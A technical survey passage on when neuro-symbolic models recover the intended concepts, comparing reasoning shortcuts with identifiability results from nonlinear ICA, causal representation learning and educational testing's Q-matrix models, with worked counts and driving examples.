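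AND is multiplication of two bits, and Xu finds a corresponding pattern in models trained on digit arithmetic. Across ten training runs per task, 94 wrong readings of the digits preserved the label, and all occurred where the answer was a product equal to zero. None occurred at the 48 target values where, according to Xu's theory, symmetries connect all the alternatives. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 played the role of 0, the errors moved from 0 to 7.

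This supports the theory's prediction of where errors can go undetected, but it is weaker evidence about systematic remappings. The 94 errors came from 40,000 evaluations, so the models usually read the digits correctly. If one digit is 0, a model can misread the other without changing the product, so ordinary mistakes go unnoticed. Xu simulated independent mistakes at each model's error rates and found them in the same place, but there were 6.2 per run, compared with 9.4 for the trained models. The location therefore follows from the rule alone, while the additional errors suggest that training also contributes something.

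### When the rules are learned too

So far the rules have been fixed, like the known distribution in factor analysis. If the model learns its inference layer, the condition weakens, as it does in ICA when the distribution is unknown. A remapping α is then allowed if some learnable layer β satisfies β(α(g)) = β\*(g) on the support, even if α does not preserve β\*. In a two-bit task with a fully flexible layer, this excludes only the remappings that merge bit combinations with different labels.

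Bortolotti and colleagues count pairs of a remapping and an inference layer, and subtract the pairs that match the truth up to ICA equivalence. To apply their formula to the two-bit tasks, suppose the inference layer β gives label 0 to n of the four learned combinations and label 1 to the other 4 − n. Under XOR, the two combinations with true label 0 can each map to any of the n, and the two with label 1 to any of the 4 − n, which gives n²(4 − n)² remappings. There are 4, 6 and 4 such layers for n = 1, 2 and 3, so the total is 4 × 9 + 6 × 16 + 4 × 9 = 168 pairs. For AND, the number of remappings is n³(4 − n), and the total is 216 pairs. Each of the eight ICA-equivalent remappings has one matching layer, so 160 joint reasoning shortcuts remain for XOR and 208 for AND.

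Removing the collapses is no longer enough to prevent mixing under XOR. All 24 one-to-one remappings now fit the labels under either rule, because the inference layer can adapt to any of them, and 16 of the 24 mix the concepts. Per-concept extractors still help, because under either rule an extractor that gave the same output for 0 and 1 would merge two combinations with different labels. Each extractor must therefore be either correct or reversed. That leaves four remappings, all within ICA equivalence, and the learned inference layer undoes any reversals.

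## Is recovery up to renaming good enough?

Theorems in ICA and causal representation learning usually leave the order and scale of the hidden factors undetermined. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ask whether the ambiguity such theorems leave is acceptable for the task. They discuss interpreting language models, but the question matters here too. The ambiguity is usually harmless if someone inspects the factors and names them afterwards. A neuro-symbolic model with fixed rules has no such step, because its rules already contain the names. In their longer 2023 paper, Marconato and colleagues therefore count a model as correct only if its distribution over concepts equals the true one for every input.

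Designers can easily overlook this requirement because in ordinary logic programming, a symbol means whatever the programmer uses it to mean. Marconato and colleagues imagine a program for adding two digits, with ten symbols for the left digit and ten for the right. A trained network might use the symbols intended for the left digit to represent the right one, and no one could detect this from the sums.

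### Reusing the driving concepts in an ambulance

In an emergency, the ambulance from the earlier example should stop only for pedestrians. Suppose it reuses one of the two faulty driving extractors, either the one that swaps the two names or the one that reports both hazards as a red light. Applying the emergency rule to their outputs gives these actions:

| Scene | Correct action | Swap | Collapse |
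|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | go | go | go |
| Red light only | go | stop | go |
| Pedestrian only | stop | go | go |
| Both | stop | stop | go |

With either extractor, the ambulance drives at pedestrians. An engineer who notices the swap only has to exchange the two names in the emergency rule to make every action correct, without retraining. Changing the rule can't repair the collapse, because any rule must choose the same action for all of the last three scenes, so the ambulance would either endanger pedestrians or wait at every red light.

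Even if nobody reuses the concepts, an unnoticed swap makes the model's explanations wrong and undermines formal verification, as Marconato and colleagues point out. An engineer might prove that the car stops whenever the concept "pedestrian" is true, but if the names "pedestrian" and "red light" are swapped, they have proved only that the car stops at red lights.

Some confusions between concepts do no harm. In BDD-OIA, a dataset of real driving scenes, the rules for whether the road is clear treat cars, people, riders and other obstacles alike. A model that confuses these obstacles can still drive correctly under any rule that doesn't distinguish between them.

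### When the model learns its own rules

If a model learns its own rules, Bortolotti and colleagues accept any renaming of the concepts that the inference layer undoes. A model has the intended semantics if there is a reordering P of the concepts, and a set of invertible functions ψ that relabel the values of each concept separately, such that

α(g) = ψ(P(g)) and β(c) = β\*(P⁻¹(ψ⁻¹(c))).

The first equation is ICA equivalence, and the second inverts the renaming. Together they give β(α(g)) = β\*(g) for every combination of concepts, including those missing from the training data. For example, a driving model could learn "no pedestrian" as its first concept and "red light" as its second, with the rule "stop if the first is false or the second is true".

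A joint reasoning shortcut is a model that reaches maximum likelihood without the intended semantics. Bortolotti and colleagues prove that, under extremality, every model with maximum likelihood has the intended semantics if the task has no deterministic joint shortcuts. Their result is the counterpart of the identifiability theorem for fixed rules, which also requires extremality.

The theorem needs a restricted extractor to be useful. Otherwise, as in the two-bit tasks, a fully flexible inference layer can adapt to permutations that mix the concepts. With two or more concepts, the number of joint shortcuts is then never zero, whatever the rule. (This observation and the next one are worked out here.)

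The proof also has a gap, because it assumes that only one remapping fits any given inference layer. XOR with per-concept extractors is a counterexample. Its deterministic solutions all have the intended semantics, but the same layer fits both an extractor that reads both bits correctly and one that flips both. An extractor that gives each of these readings probability one half always gets the label right, yet its concepts are not a renaming of the true ones. Extractors that process each bit's image separately cannot mix the two readings, because they would have to coordinate the flips, but the proof allows any mixture of the deterministic remappings.

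The definition is also more lenient than the standard for fixed rules. Because the driving rule is symmetric, a model that swaps its two concepts has the intended semantics under this definition, although it would fail in the ambulance. Bortolotti and colleagues state that with the rules fixed, the number of joint shortcuts equals the number of ordinary ones. Under their own definition, this holds only if the identity is the only renaming that preserves the rule. The driving task has 26 ordinary shortcuts, but only 25 of them are joint shortcuts, because the definition allows the swap.

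### Three ways to get a joint shortcut

The concepts can be wrong even when the rules are right up to renaming. This is the familiar kind of shortcut, such as reporting every pedestrian as a red light.

The rules can also be wrong while the concepts are right. Suppose no training scene contains both a pedestrian and a red light. A model could detect each perfectly and learn to stop when exactly one of them is present. It would make no mistakes in training but would drive on when it met both. This can happen only if some combinations of concepts are missing from the training data, because correct concepts and a label for every combination determine the whole rule.

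In the remaining case, both are wrong. Bortolotti and colleagues give an example in which the label is 1 if the sum of two digits is odd and 0 otherwise. The training pairs are even–even, odd–odd and odd–even, but never even–odd. A model can reduce each digit to its parity, 0 for even and 1 for odd, and subtract the second from the first. This gives the correct labels for the training pairs, 0, 0 and 1, but gives −1 for an even–odd pair, which is not a valid label. Bortolotti and colleagues attribute such solutions to simplicity bias, a tendency of training to favor simple functions. In experiments covered later, they found widespread collapse on this task.

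### How many joint shortcuts are there?

For the same parity task with all pairs in training, Bortolotti and colleagues report 64 ordinary shortcuts and about 100,000 joint ones for digits from 0 to 4, but a hand count shows that these figures are for digits from 0 to 3. Their appendix lists 63 and about 111,000 in the row labelled N = 4. It describes the digits as running from 0 to N, but the counts in its rows fit only digits from 0 to N − 1.

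The figures also depend on using one shared reader for both images and allowing the model to exchange the two readings. As before, a shared reader must either preserve or reverse the parity of every digit, which allows 2 × 2⁴ = 32 readers for digits from 0 to 3. Allowing the exchange doubles this to 64, and removing the identity leaves 63 shortcuts. With digits from 0 to 4 there are 3³ × 2² + 2³ × 3² = 180 readers, which gives 179 shortcuts without the exchange and 359 with it.

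When the model also learns the rule, a reader only has to avoid merging even digits with odd ones. The rule is a table with 16 entries for four digits. If the reader uses only m of the four values, the training labels determine m² entries, and each of the other 16 − m² can be 0 or 1. Twelve readers use two values, 48 use three and 24 use all four, so the number of solutions is

12 × 2¹² + 48 × 2⁷ + 24 × 1 = 55,320.

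Doubling this for the exchange and subtracting the 48 solutions with the intended semantics gives 110,592 joint shortcuts. The same calculation for other ranges agrees with the estimates in the appendix:

| Digits | Ordinary shortcuts | Joint shortcuts | Joint shortcuts without duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 11 | 384 | 12 |
| 0 to 3 | 63 | 110,592 | 120 |
| 0 to 4 | 359 | 115,834,880 | 1,480 |

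The last column counts solutions as the same if their rules differ only in entries the model never uses. Such solutions give identical outputs for every pair of digits, so this column better measures how much harder the problem becomes. For digits from 0 to 3, learning the rule roughly doubles the number of shortcuts, whereas by the full count the increase is more than a thousandfold. The increase in the last column is larger for wider ranges of digits. For eight digits, the appendix estimates about 262,000 ordinary shortcuts and 4.2 million joint ones without duplicates.

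### Finding the names after training

Even when a model has the intended semantics, someone still has to name its concepts. Bortolotti and colleagues run the model on annotated test images, measure the correlation between each true value and each learned value, and use the Hungarian matching algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation. For ten digits, the algorithm finds this pairing without trying all 3,628,800 possibilities. The researchers then use the same pairing to translate the learned rule into the true names.

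One of their models learned digit addition with scrambled names. In its rule table, "0" plus "0" was 8, so its "0" stood for 4. Once its names were matched to the true digits, the table showed ordinary addition. The correct names could also have been found without annotated images, because adding a learned digit to itself gives twice its true value. The rule "red light or pedestrian" has no such clue, because swapping its two concepts leaves it unchanged.

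One-to-one matching cannot undo a collapse, in which a model gives several concepts the same value. Another of their models, trained to predict parity, used only two values for all ten digits. Each value can be matched to only one digit, so the model still misreads at least eight of the ten.

Matching also fails when the learned concepts mix the true ones. In the earlier example, the second learned bit is 1 exactly when the two true bits are equal. If all four combinations are equally common, this bit has zero correlation with either true bit. The algorithm still returns a pairing, so one has to check the renamed concepts' accuracy. Matching whole combinations instead of single concepts would solve this, since the remapping is one-to-one, but it requires an annotated example of every combination.

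The number of annotations shows what ICA equivalence is worth in practice. In the driving task, if the only possibilities are the correct names and the swap, a single annotated image of a pedestrian without a red light settles the matter. If all 27 remappings are possible, the annotator needs an image of each of the three scenes that mean "stop". With 21 yes-or-no concepts that vary freely, six well-chosen images can identify any reordering and any reversal of values. Each concept needs its own pattern of presence and absence across the six images, with no pattern the reverse of another, and there are 32 such patterns. Without ICA equivalence, the annotator may need all 2²¹ combinations, or about 2.1 million. (These counts are worked out here and assume that the extractor always treats the same combination in the same way.)

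Marconato and colleagues think a model is unlikely to reach ICA equivalence by chance. They suggest preventing collapse during training so that renaming is more likely to work afterwards.

### Recovering only the concepts that matter

One can also relax the standard by asking for fewer factors. A picture may depend on a thousand hidden factors when the user cares about only five. In *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) try to recover only those five. The knowledge base in neuro-symbolic learning also limits which factors must be recovered, since it includes pedestrians and red lights but not the weather.

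Rajendran and colleagues define a basic concept as a direction a in the space of hidden factors z. The concept's value for a picture is the weighted sum a·z. The learner has a base data set and several others that someone has filtered for particular concept values, such as pictures of dark red objects. The filter is imprecise, so a picture is more likely to pass the closer its value is to the target b. For a single concept, the filtered distribution is

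p_b(z) ∝ p(z) · exp(−(a·z − b)² / 2σ²)

where σ measures how imprecise the filter is. As in the theorems on auxiliary variables and interventions, the proof compares log densities between data sets. The unknown distribution p(z) cancels and leaves a quadratic expression in a·z. The other hidden factors can therefore have any distribution and can depend on the concepts.

For n concepts, n + 2 data sets (the base set and n + 1 filtered ones) are typically enough. The target values must vary enough, and for any two concepts, each must have a data set that filters on it but not on the other. That makes seven data sets for five concepts, whereas Rajendran and colleagues estimate that recovering all thousand factors would take about a thousand. They also show that adapting the proof by Khemakhem and colleagues would require 2n + 1 data sets, or eleven for five concepts. In simulations with two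 to four concepts and three to eight hidden factors, learned and true concept values had an average correlation of 0.86 to 0.98.

The theorem reduces the number of factors to recover, but it recovers each concept's value only up to order, scale and shift, so the concepts remain unnamed. The learner doesn't need to know which concepts each data set was filtered on, but a person who selected the dark red objects does know. Since no two concepts have the same pattern of filters, a record of the filters is enough to name them all.

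## Does a knowledge base act like an auxiliary variable?

An auxiliary variable and a knowledge base both help rule out wrong accounts of hidden quantities. An auxiliary variable u is data, with a value for each picture, whereas a knowledge base is the same for every picture and affects training only through the labels. One can therefore compare u with the label, compare the rules with a restriction on the mixing function, or treat the rules as a known measuring instrument. Arguments without a cited source are this report's own.

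### The label as the auxiliary variable

Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner list class labels among the possible auxiliary variables, so the label of a neuro-symbolic task is an obvious candidate. For digit addition, with the sum as u, the main conditions of nonlinear ICA come out as follows:

| Condition | Digit sum as u |
|---|---|
| The input determines the factors | Holds by assumption |
| u changes the factors' distributions | Holds: a sum of 3 allows the digits 0 to 3, a sum of 17 only 8 and 9 |
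| The factors are independent once u is known | Fails |
| Several values of u are possible at every point of the factor space | Fails |
| The factors are continuous | Fails |

Two digits can be independent in the training set as a whole but dependent among pictures with the same sum. For example, a sum of 3 comes from (0, 3), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (3, 0), so among pictures with that sum, either digit determines the other. The digits cause the sum, and two causes usually become dependent once their common effect is known. The usual auxiliary variables are causes of the latent variables rather than effects, as when the day affects the position and brightness of a disc.

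Rules other than addition have the same problem. If every combination of concepts occurs, the concepts can be independent given a label only if the combinations with that label form a complete grid. The three scenes that mean "stop" do not form one, because one has no red light and another has no pedestrian, but the scene with neither means "go". A yes-or-no rule can meet the independence condition for both labels only if it depends on a single concept.

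The theorem of Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner also requires 2n + 1 values of u at every point of the factor space, or five for two digits. The sum has 19 possible values, but each pair of digits has only one. The same problem rules out Yi and colleagues' theorem, which compares log p(z | u) for different values of u at the same z. Here all but one of these are minus infinity. The ICA proof also differentiates with respect to the factors, which is impossible for digits because they are discrete.

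The sum can still identify the digits, as it does when each image has its own reader and all pairs occur. The proof for that case uses the equation a(i) + b(j) = i + j, which makes the two readings depend on each other. The sum is therefore informative because of the same dependence that disqualifies it as an auxiliary variable.

*I Don't Need u* (2021) argues that the choice of auxiliary variable u determines which factors a method finds, so different choices cannot be expected to give the same representation. They would do so if the same factors met the conditions under both choices, but nothing guarantees that. This is another reason for caution, because a neuro-symbolic designer needs "pedestrian" to mean the same thing under the car's rule and the ambulance's.

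### The rules as a restriction on the model

Some ICA theorems need less variation in u, or none, because they restrict the mixing function. Wu cites an example by Yang and colleagues in which two observed classes are enough if the mixing function preserves volume, instead of the usual 2n + 1 for n Gaussian factors.

Rules can act as a restriction of this kind if the label counts as part of the observation. Write

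(x, y) = (f(g, s), β\*(g))

where g stands for the concepts and s for style. The learner knows the second part of this enlarged mixing function completely and the first part not at all. A one-to-one relabelling ξ of the concept combinations is then an ambiguity only if β\*(ξ(g)) = β\*(g) for every g. Under XOR and AND, the relabellings that remain are the one-to-one remappings already counted.

The comparison also shows how little the rules restrict. In ICA, the mixing function is unknown but invertible, whereas β\* is known but usually not invertible. The rules also contain no information about f. For example, "Stop if there is a pedestrian" does not describe what a pedestrian looks like. In neuro-symbolic learning, per-concept extractors, not the knowledge base, supply the kind of information that sparsity conditions supply in ICA. Collapses also remain possible.

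### The rules as a measurement model

Educational testing offers a closer match. A student's skills are hidden, the answers are observed, and a table called the Q-matrix lists the skills each question requires. *Partial Identifiability of Restricted Latent Class Models* (Gu and Xu, 2018) describes two forms of the TOEFL reading test, with 39 and 40 questions. Content experts wrote the Q-matrices for four skills, including knowing word meanings and connecting information.

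In the DINA model ("deterministic input, noisy 'and' gate"), a student who has every required skill answers correctly except for an occasional slip, and any other student answers correctly only by guessing. Each question has its own probabilities of slipping and guessing. The answers are independent given the student's skills. A related model, DINO, replaces "every required skill" with "at least one". The rule "stop for a pedestrian or a red light" is a DINO question without slips or guesses.

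In this comparison, a student corresponds to a scene, a skill to a concept, a question to a label, and the Q-matrix to the knowledge base. But a student answers many questions, while a scene often has a single label. Testing also has no counterpart to the picture, so the aim in testing is to estimate the slipping and guessing probabilities and the share of students with each combination of skills.

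In *The Sufficient and Necessary Condition for the Identifiability and Estimability* (2017), Gu and Xu assume that the table is known, that every combination of skills occurs, and that students with the required skills do better than those who guess. They prove that the data then determine all these quantities exactly when three conditions hold:

- For every skill, some question requires that skill alone.
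- At least three questions require each skill.
- If one sets aside a single-skill question for each skill, no two skills appear in exactly the same remaining questions.

Of the ten questions in their example of a failure, one requires only the first skill, one requires only the second, and eight require both. This design meets the first two conditions but not the third. In their simulated population, 10% of students have neither skill, 30% only the first, 40% only the second and 20% both, and every probability of slipping or guessing is 0.2. Solving their equations for an alternative gives, for example, a population in which 37% have only the first skill and 33% only the second, with guessing probabilities of 0.10 and 0.29 on the two single-skill questions. (The alternative values were computed for this report.) Each pattern of answers is as frequent in one population as in the other, so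 testing more students would not distinguish them.

Without slips and guesses, only the first condition matters. It holds exactly when different combinations of skills give different patterns of correct answers. It fails if no question tests a skill alone, because a student with just that skill gets the same questions right as a student with no skills. This is the condition for unrestricted extractors, that each label must come from a single combination, applied to the whole list of labels at once. Noise makes the repeated questions necessary, and most of the theory of reasoning shortcuts assumes there is no noise.

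Gu and Xu (2018) note in *Sufficient and Necessary Conditions for the Identifiability of the Q-matrix* that when the first condition fails, some combinations become equivalent and no data can determine their separate shares. An analyst can report such combinations as a single group. But a concept extractor usually outputs only one of them, and the labels are not enough to check whether it is the correct one.

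### Labels that only one combination can produce

A label can also be informative when it depends on more than one concept. Marconato and colleagues give the example of a pair of digits labeled with the larger of the two. Only (0, 0) has the label 0, so any picture with that label must show two zeros.

For an extractor that looks at both images together, this settles one combination out of 100. The label 9, by contrast, comes from 19 pairs, which the extractor can still confuse in any way. But if each image has its own reader, the label 0 settles everything. Both readers must read 0 as 0, and for a picture that pairs the digit i with a 0,

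max(a(i), 0) = i, and therefore a(i) = i.

The same argument applies to the second reader. Once the readers can recognize a zero, every picture containing a zero works like a single-skill question about the other digit. This requires each reader to treat a digit the same way whatever appears next to it, which the rule cannot guarantee.

### Dependence can help

ICA assumes that the factors are independent, at least once u is known, but in testing, dependence between skills can make the parameters identifiable. In an example from Gu and Xu's 2018 paper on the Q-matrix, two questions require only the first skill and two require only the second, which breaks the condition of three questions per skill. The parameters are still identifiable if the two skills are dependent, but if they are independent, infinitely many sets of parameters give the same distribution of answers.

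The failure occurs because, when the skills are independent, the two questions about each skill form a separate problem with more unknowns than equations. The five unknowns are the share of students with the skill, two slipping probabilities and two guessing probabilities. Two yes-or-no answers have four possible patterns, whose probabilities give only three independent numbers. When the skills are dependent, the answers about one skill also carry information about the other. In simulations with 100 randomly chosen sets of parameters, the estimation errors shrank towards zero as the number of students grew to 100,000, but more slowly when the skills were nearly independent.

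Zhang, Wang and Gu (2026), in *Discrete Causal Representation Learning*, apply this kind of model to hidden factors that influence one another. The factors are binary, and each observed variable depends on only some of them. For almost all parameter values, one data set determines the factors' distribution and the table of which observed variables depend on which factors, up to a relabelling of the factors. Discreteness and a sparse table can therefore be enough to identify hidden factors without an auxiliary variable or intervention.

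### Names from rules, variation from data

Gu and Xu's work on the Q-matrix also shows what a known table contributes. Under the DINA model, the same three conditions are necessary and sufficient for strict identifiability whether the table is known or has to be learned along with the parameters. Eight skills need at least 12 questions in either case. A learned table is recovered only up to the order of its columns, so knowing the table adds that order, and with it the names of the skills. In more general models, two questions about a skill are sometimes enough to identify the parameters for almost all values if the table is known, whereas an unknown table requires three.

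This resembles Liang and colleagues' result that knowing the causal graph does not reduce the number of interventions needed in the worst case. But two concepts can be distinguished using a table only if their columns differ. The driving rule is a table with one row, in which "red light" and "pedestrian" both have a 1, so it cannot rule out swapping them. If a table has a single-skill question for every skill, its columns all differ.

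An auxiliary variable supplies variation rather than names for the concepts, and the driving task shows how that variation can complement a rule. Suppose that red lights and pedestrians occur independently, and that the learner accepts only extractors that keep the four kinds of scene distinct and whose learned concepts are independent. If each hazard appears in half of a city's scenes, all four kinds are equally common. Independence then excludes none of the six one-to-one remappings that fit the rule.

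In a second city, red lights appear in 40% of scenes and pedestrians in 10%. Neither appears in 54% of scenes, only a red light in 36%, only a pedestrian in 6%, and both in 4%. An extractor that exchanges "red light only" with "both" would report red lights in 40% of scenes, pedestrians in 42%, and both together in 36%. If the learned concepts were independent, the last figure would be about 17%, so the learner rejects this extractor. The constraints leave the following numbers of one-to-one remappings:

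| Constraint | Remappings left |
|---|---|
| None | 24 |
| The driving rule | 6 |
| Independence in the second city | 8 |
| Both | 2 |

The eight remappings are those that ICA equivalence allows. The rule excludes any that reverse a concept's values, because "go" requires both hazards to be absent. Neither constraint can exclude the remaining two, which are the identity and the swap of the two concepts.

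Data from the second city alone is enough here, whereas continuous factors can never be identified from independence in a single environment. Pedestrians and red lights would still have to be independent within each city. On real streets both cluster at junctions, so u would have to record at least whether the picture shows a junction.

### Classifiers that recover continuous factors

There are also theorems in which ordinary class labels do serve as an auxiliary variable. Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, study a standard classifier, in which a neural network computes a representation h and a linear layer turns it into class probabilities. They assume that the hidden factors z lie on a sphere in d dimensions. Each class c has a centre v_c on the sphere, and its members scatter around this centre with density

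p(z | c) ∝ exp(κ v_c·z)

where a larger κ means a tighter cluster. A continuous one-to-one function then turns z into the picture.

To see why classification recovers the factors, suppose that all classes are equally common. The true log-odds between classes c and a are κ(v_c − v_a)·z. The classifier's log-odds are (w_c − w_a)·h, where w_c contains the weights for class c. With unlimited data, minimising the cross-entropy loss makes the two equal:

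(w_c − w_a)·h = κ(v_c − v_a)·z

If the differences between centres span all d dimensions, which requires at least d + 1 classes, these equations imply that h is an invertible linear function of z. This is weaker than ICA equivalence because each coordinate of h can still mix several factors. The class names also don't identify the individual factors.

The result depends on overlapping classes. Every z is possible in every class, so the best classifier gives every class a nonzero probability, and the exact probabilities contain the information about z. When rules determine the label, the best classifier always gives the correct label a probability of 1. The true log-odds are then infinite, and the equation provides no information about the concepts.

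In simulations by Reizinger and colleagues with five factors and 100 classes, a linear function of the representation explained 99.8% of the variation in the true factors. With much tighter clusters (κ = 50 instead of 10), this fell to 65.5%. They suggest this is because the samples crowd too closely around the centres. Tighter clusters overlap less, so the drop also fits the argument about certainty. With 20 factors, the figure was 82.1%.

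They also trained networks to recognise the category of an object in rendered and photographed scenes, then used a linear function to recover the object's other properties. For one set of simple shapes, the correlation with horizontal position was 0.99, but the raw pixels already gave 0.92. For photographs from another set, the correlation with vertical position rose from 0.44 for pixels to 0.71. These results show that a classifier can retain information its labels don't require, but they are weaker evidence for the theorem because the pictures may not meet its assumptions.

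### Finding concepts by comparing classes

*Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng, Xie and Zhang, 2025) uses labels differently. Its concepts are continuous hidden factors, and each class affects the distributions of some concepts but not others. The class "shark", for example, affects "predator", "sleek body" and "ocean", while "turtle" affects "shell" and "ocean". The concepts are independent given the class, which is more plausible here than for rule-based labels because the class comes before the concepts. Wings and feathers tend to occur together across animals, but the class "bird" may explain why.

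Comparing two classes separates the concepts that belong to only one of them from all the concepts of the other. Comparing sharks with turtles separates "shell" from "ocean", but not "predator" from "sleek body", which belong to the same class. To recover every class-dependent concept up to ICA equivalence, Zheng and colleagues require structural diversity. This means that for each concept, there must be a group of classes in which exactly one class involves that concept, while the remaining classes together involve all the other concepts.

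An equivalent and simpler condition is that, for any two concepts, some class involves the first but not the second, and another class involves the second but not the first. Lee and colleagues require the same pattern of their environments, so here too six classes can be enough for 20 concepts, instead of the usual 41. But if every breed of dog barks and is furry, comparing breeds cannot separate the two traits.

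In exchange, the learner must prefer models with few links between classes and concepts, and the links must show up in how the concepts change with the class. The proof treats the class variables as continuous because it differentiates the concepts with respect to them, but the experiments encode them as zeros and ones. In simulations that met the conditions, the method recovered the concepts better than a baseline without the structural conditions. On pictures of clothes, where there were no true values for comparison, it found factors that the researchers named "sleeve length" and "shoulder width" after looking at the images.

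The table of classes and concepts resembles a Q-matrix, and Zheng and colleagues prove that the data determine it up to the order of the concepts. A designer could also supply the table in advance, for example as a zoologist's list of the traits that each species affects. Structural diversity ensures that no two concepts have the same pattern of classes, so this knowledge base would provide a name for every factor recovered from the variation across class labels.

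## What plays the part of an intervention in concept learning?

Neuro-symbolic data sets rarely include anything like the interventions used in causal representation learning. Designers can sometimes get a second set of labels for the same concepts, pairs of inputs that differ in a known way, or annotations of the concepts themselves instead. Counts and derivations without a named source were worked out for this report.

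### Several tasks on the same concepts

A model may have to learn several tasks that use the same concepts, each with its own label and rule. In their longer 2023 paper, Marconato and colleagues prove that fitting all the tasks is equivalent to fitting one task whose rule is the conjunction of all the rules. The only concept remappings that remain possible are those that preserve the labels in every task. The tasks don't have to share images, but the result assumes that the concepts have the same distribution in each task.

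XOR and AND show how much this can help. With an unrestricted extractor, they allow 16 and 27 remappings separately. Together they give these labels:

| True concepts | XOR | AND |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 |

Only 01 and 10 still share both labels, so each can map to either, while 00 and 11 must map to themselves. This leaves 2² = 4 remappings. Two are one-to-one (the identity and the swap of the two concepts), and the other two map 01 and 10 to the same value. If each concept has its own extractor, only the identity remains, but in that case AND is enough without XOR.

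The XOR and AND labels are the binary digits of the sum of the two bits, so this is digit addition restricted to 0 and 1. Both rules are symmetric in their inputs, and adding more symmetric rules would never exclude swapping the two concepts, though an asymmetric rule can. If one task's label is the XOR and the other's is the first concept, each of the four concept combinations gets a different pair of labels, and even an unrestricted extractor has no shortcut.

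The car's rule and the ambulance's emergency rule also break the symmetry between red lights and pedestrians. Suppose the training data give the correct action under both rules for all four kinds of scene. The "pedestrian only" and "both" scenes get the same pair of actions, and each of the other two scenes has its own pair. This again leaves four remappings, but they are much safer than before because the extractor always detects pedestrians. It can be wrong about a red light only when a pedestrian is present, and that error affects neither vehicle's decision.

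Some pairs of tasks help more than others, as Marconato and colleagues show in their overview. In their example, a shared digit reader sees only two pairs, 4 with 5 and 3 with 2. Training it to predict the sum and whether the first digit is greater leaves shortcuts. They state that predicting the sum and the product leaves none, but this is too strong, because a sum and a product determine two numbers without determining their order. Reading 4 as 5 and 5 as 4 still gives 9 and 20. For the four digits that occur, the counts are:

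| Labels | Remappings that fit |
|---|---|
| Sum | 60 |
| Product | 8 |
| Sum and comparison | 15 |
| Sum and product | 4 |
| Sum, product and comparison | 1 |

Adding the pair 5 and 3 to the training set would also make the sum and product sufficient.

In the 2023 experiments, DeepProbLog was trained on three digit pairs. Its F1 score on the digits was 0.0 out of 100 with sums, 37.6 with products and 99.8 with both. The Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks also scored above 98 with both. But every task needs its own labels, and it may be hard to find a natural second task that removes the shortcuts the first one leaves.

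### Many sparse tasks

Unlike the attributes in Yi and colleagues' framework, a new task adds another measurement of the concepts without changing their distribution.

Representation learning also has a theorem about such measurements, proved by Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues (2022) in *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity*. The labels in each task depend on weighted sums of a few continuous factors, and the learner doesn't know the weights or which factors each task uses. It looks for one representation that lets every task's predictor fit the labels perfectly while using no more coordinates than the true predictor does.

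Suppose some tasks depend only on the disc's position and others only on its brightness. With the true factors, each task needs one coordinate. If the factors are rotated by 45 degrees into r₁ and r₂, position becomes (r₁ + r₂)/√2 and each task needs both coordinates, so a preference for sparse predictors rules out the rotation. In general, sufficiently varied tasks determine the factors up to an invertible linear map, and the sparsity preference leaves only their order and scale undetermined.

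For any two factors, some task must use the first but not the second, as with the classes of Zheng and colleagues. Tasks that use a single factor aren't necessary. With three factors, for example, tasks on each pair meet this condition. The theorem assumes infinitely many tasks with continuously varying weights, but the factors can depend on one another. In experiments with rendered 3D shapes, the method still separated strongly correlated factors, whereas a method based on linear ICA did much worse.

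The same pattern of tasks isn't enough to identify yes-or-no concepts when the extractor is unrestricted. Applying AND to each pair of three bits gives 000, 100, 010 and 001 the same three labels, so 4⁴ = 256 remappings remain. XOR on each pair also leaves 256, because reversing all three bits changes none of the labels. Weighted sums with many different weights carry far more information than three yes-or-no answers. However, a neuro-symbolic designer knows the rules, which can supply names for the concepts that Lachapelle and colleagues' learned predictors cannot.

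### Pairs that differ in one concept

Now suppose a learner has pairs of images and knows which single concept differs in each pair. One pair might show a street with and without a pedestrian, perhaps in different weather. The learner requires all the other learned concepts to stay the same. If g and g′ differ only in concept i, this means

αⱼ(g) = αⱼ(g′) for every j ≠ i,

where αⱼ is the j-th learned concept. Take any two combinations that agree on concept j. If every combination occurs, and there are pairs for every change of a single concept, we can get from one combination to the other by changing the remaining concepts one at a time. None of these steps changes αⱼ. The learned concept therefore depends on one true concept alone:

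αⱼ(g) = aⱼ(gⱼ)

Such pairs force the extractor for a street scene to behave like a per-concept extractor, even though its architecture would let it mix concepts. Separate images have the same effect in digit addition.

An extractor that always gives the same output also meets the requirement, so pairs alone don't exclude collapse. The learner can exclude it by also requiring the named concept to change in each pair. If the pairs cover every two values of each concept, every aⱼ is then one-to-one, and only which output stands for which value remains unknown. For yes-or-no concepts, one fully annotated image is enough to determine this, without any rules. Digits from 0 to 9 need nine annotated values for each concept.

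The derivation can fail when some combinations never occur. Suppose exactly one of the red and green lights is always on. No two scenes then differ in the red light alone, so "pedestrian" need not mean the same thing at a red light as at a green one. An extractor could report pedestrians correctly at green lights and report the opposite at red lights, where the car stops anyway. It would still be consistent with every available pair and every label. A pair with the same pedestrian but different lights would expose the error, provided the learner knew that only the lights had changed.

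### Known and unknown changes

The closest published guarantee is in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019), which uses an object's size as an example. To recover size separately from the other factors, a learned coordinate must have two properties. It must be consistent with size, meaning that fixing the coordinate fixes the size, and restricted to size, meaning that changing the coordinate changes no other factor.

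Pairs in which only the size stays the same ("share pairs") guarantee consistency, and pairs in which only the size changes ("change pairs") guarantee restrictiveness. Share pairs for every factor, or change pairs for every factor, guarantee both properties for all factors. With change pairs, the proof requires that every combination in the support can be reached from every other through permitted changes, which Shu and colleagues call being "zig-zag connected". The traffic lights violate this condition. Share pairs don't need it because any two combinations with the same value of the shared factor can be paired directly.

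The theorem allows factors to be discrete and to depend on one another, so it meets much of what concept learning requires. It also requires the learned model to reproduce the distribution of the images, which rules out collapse. The pairs don't always have to change one factor at a time. For example, pairs that change pedestrians and red lights, combined with pairs that change pedestrians and green lights, can isolate pedestrians.

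Pairs for a single factor guarantee only one of the two properties, but Shu and colleagues found that the two were strongly correlated across 864 trained models. They attribute the correlation to the models' built-in biases, and suspect that it has led other researchers to credit the supervision with more than it guarantees.

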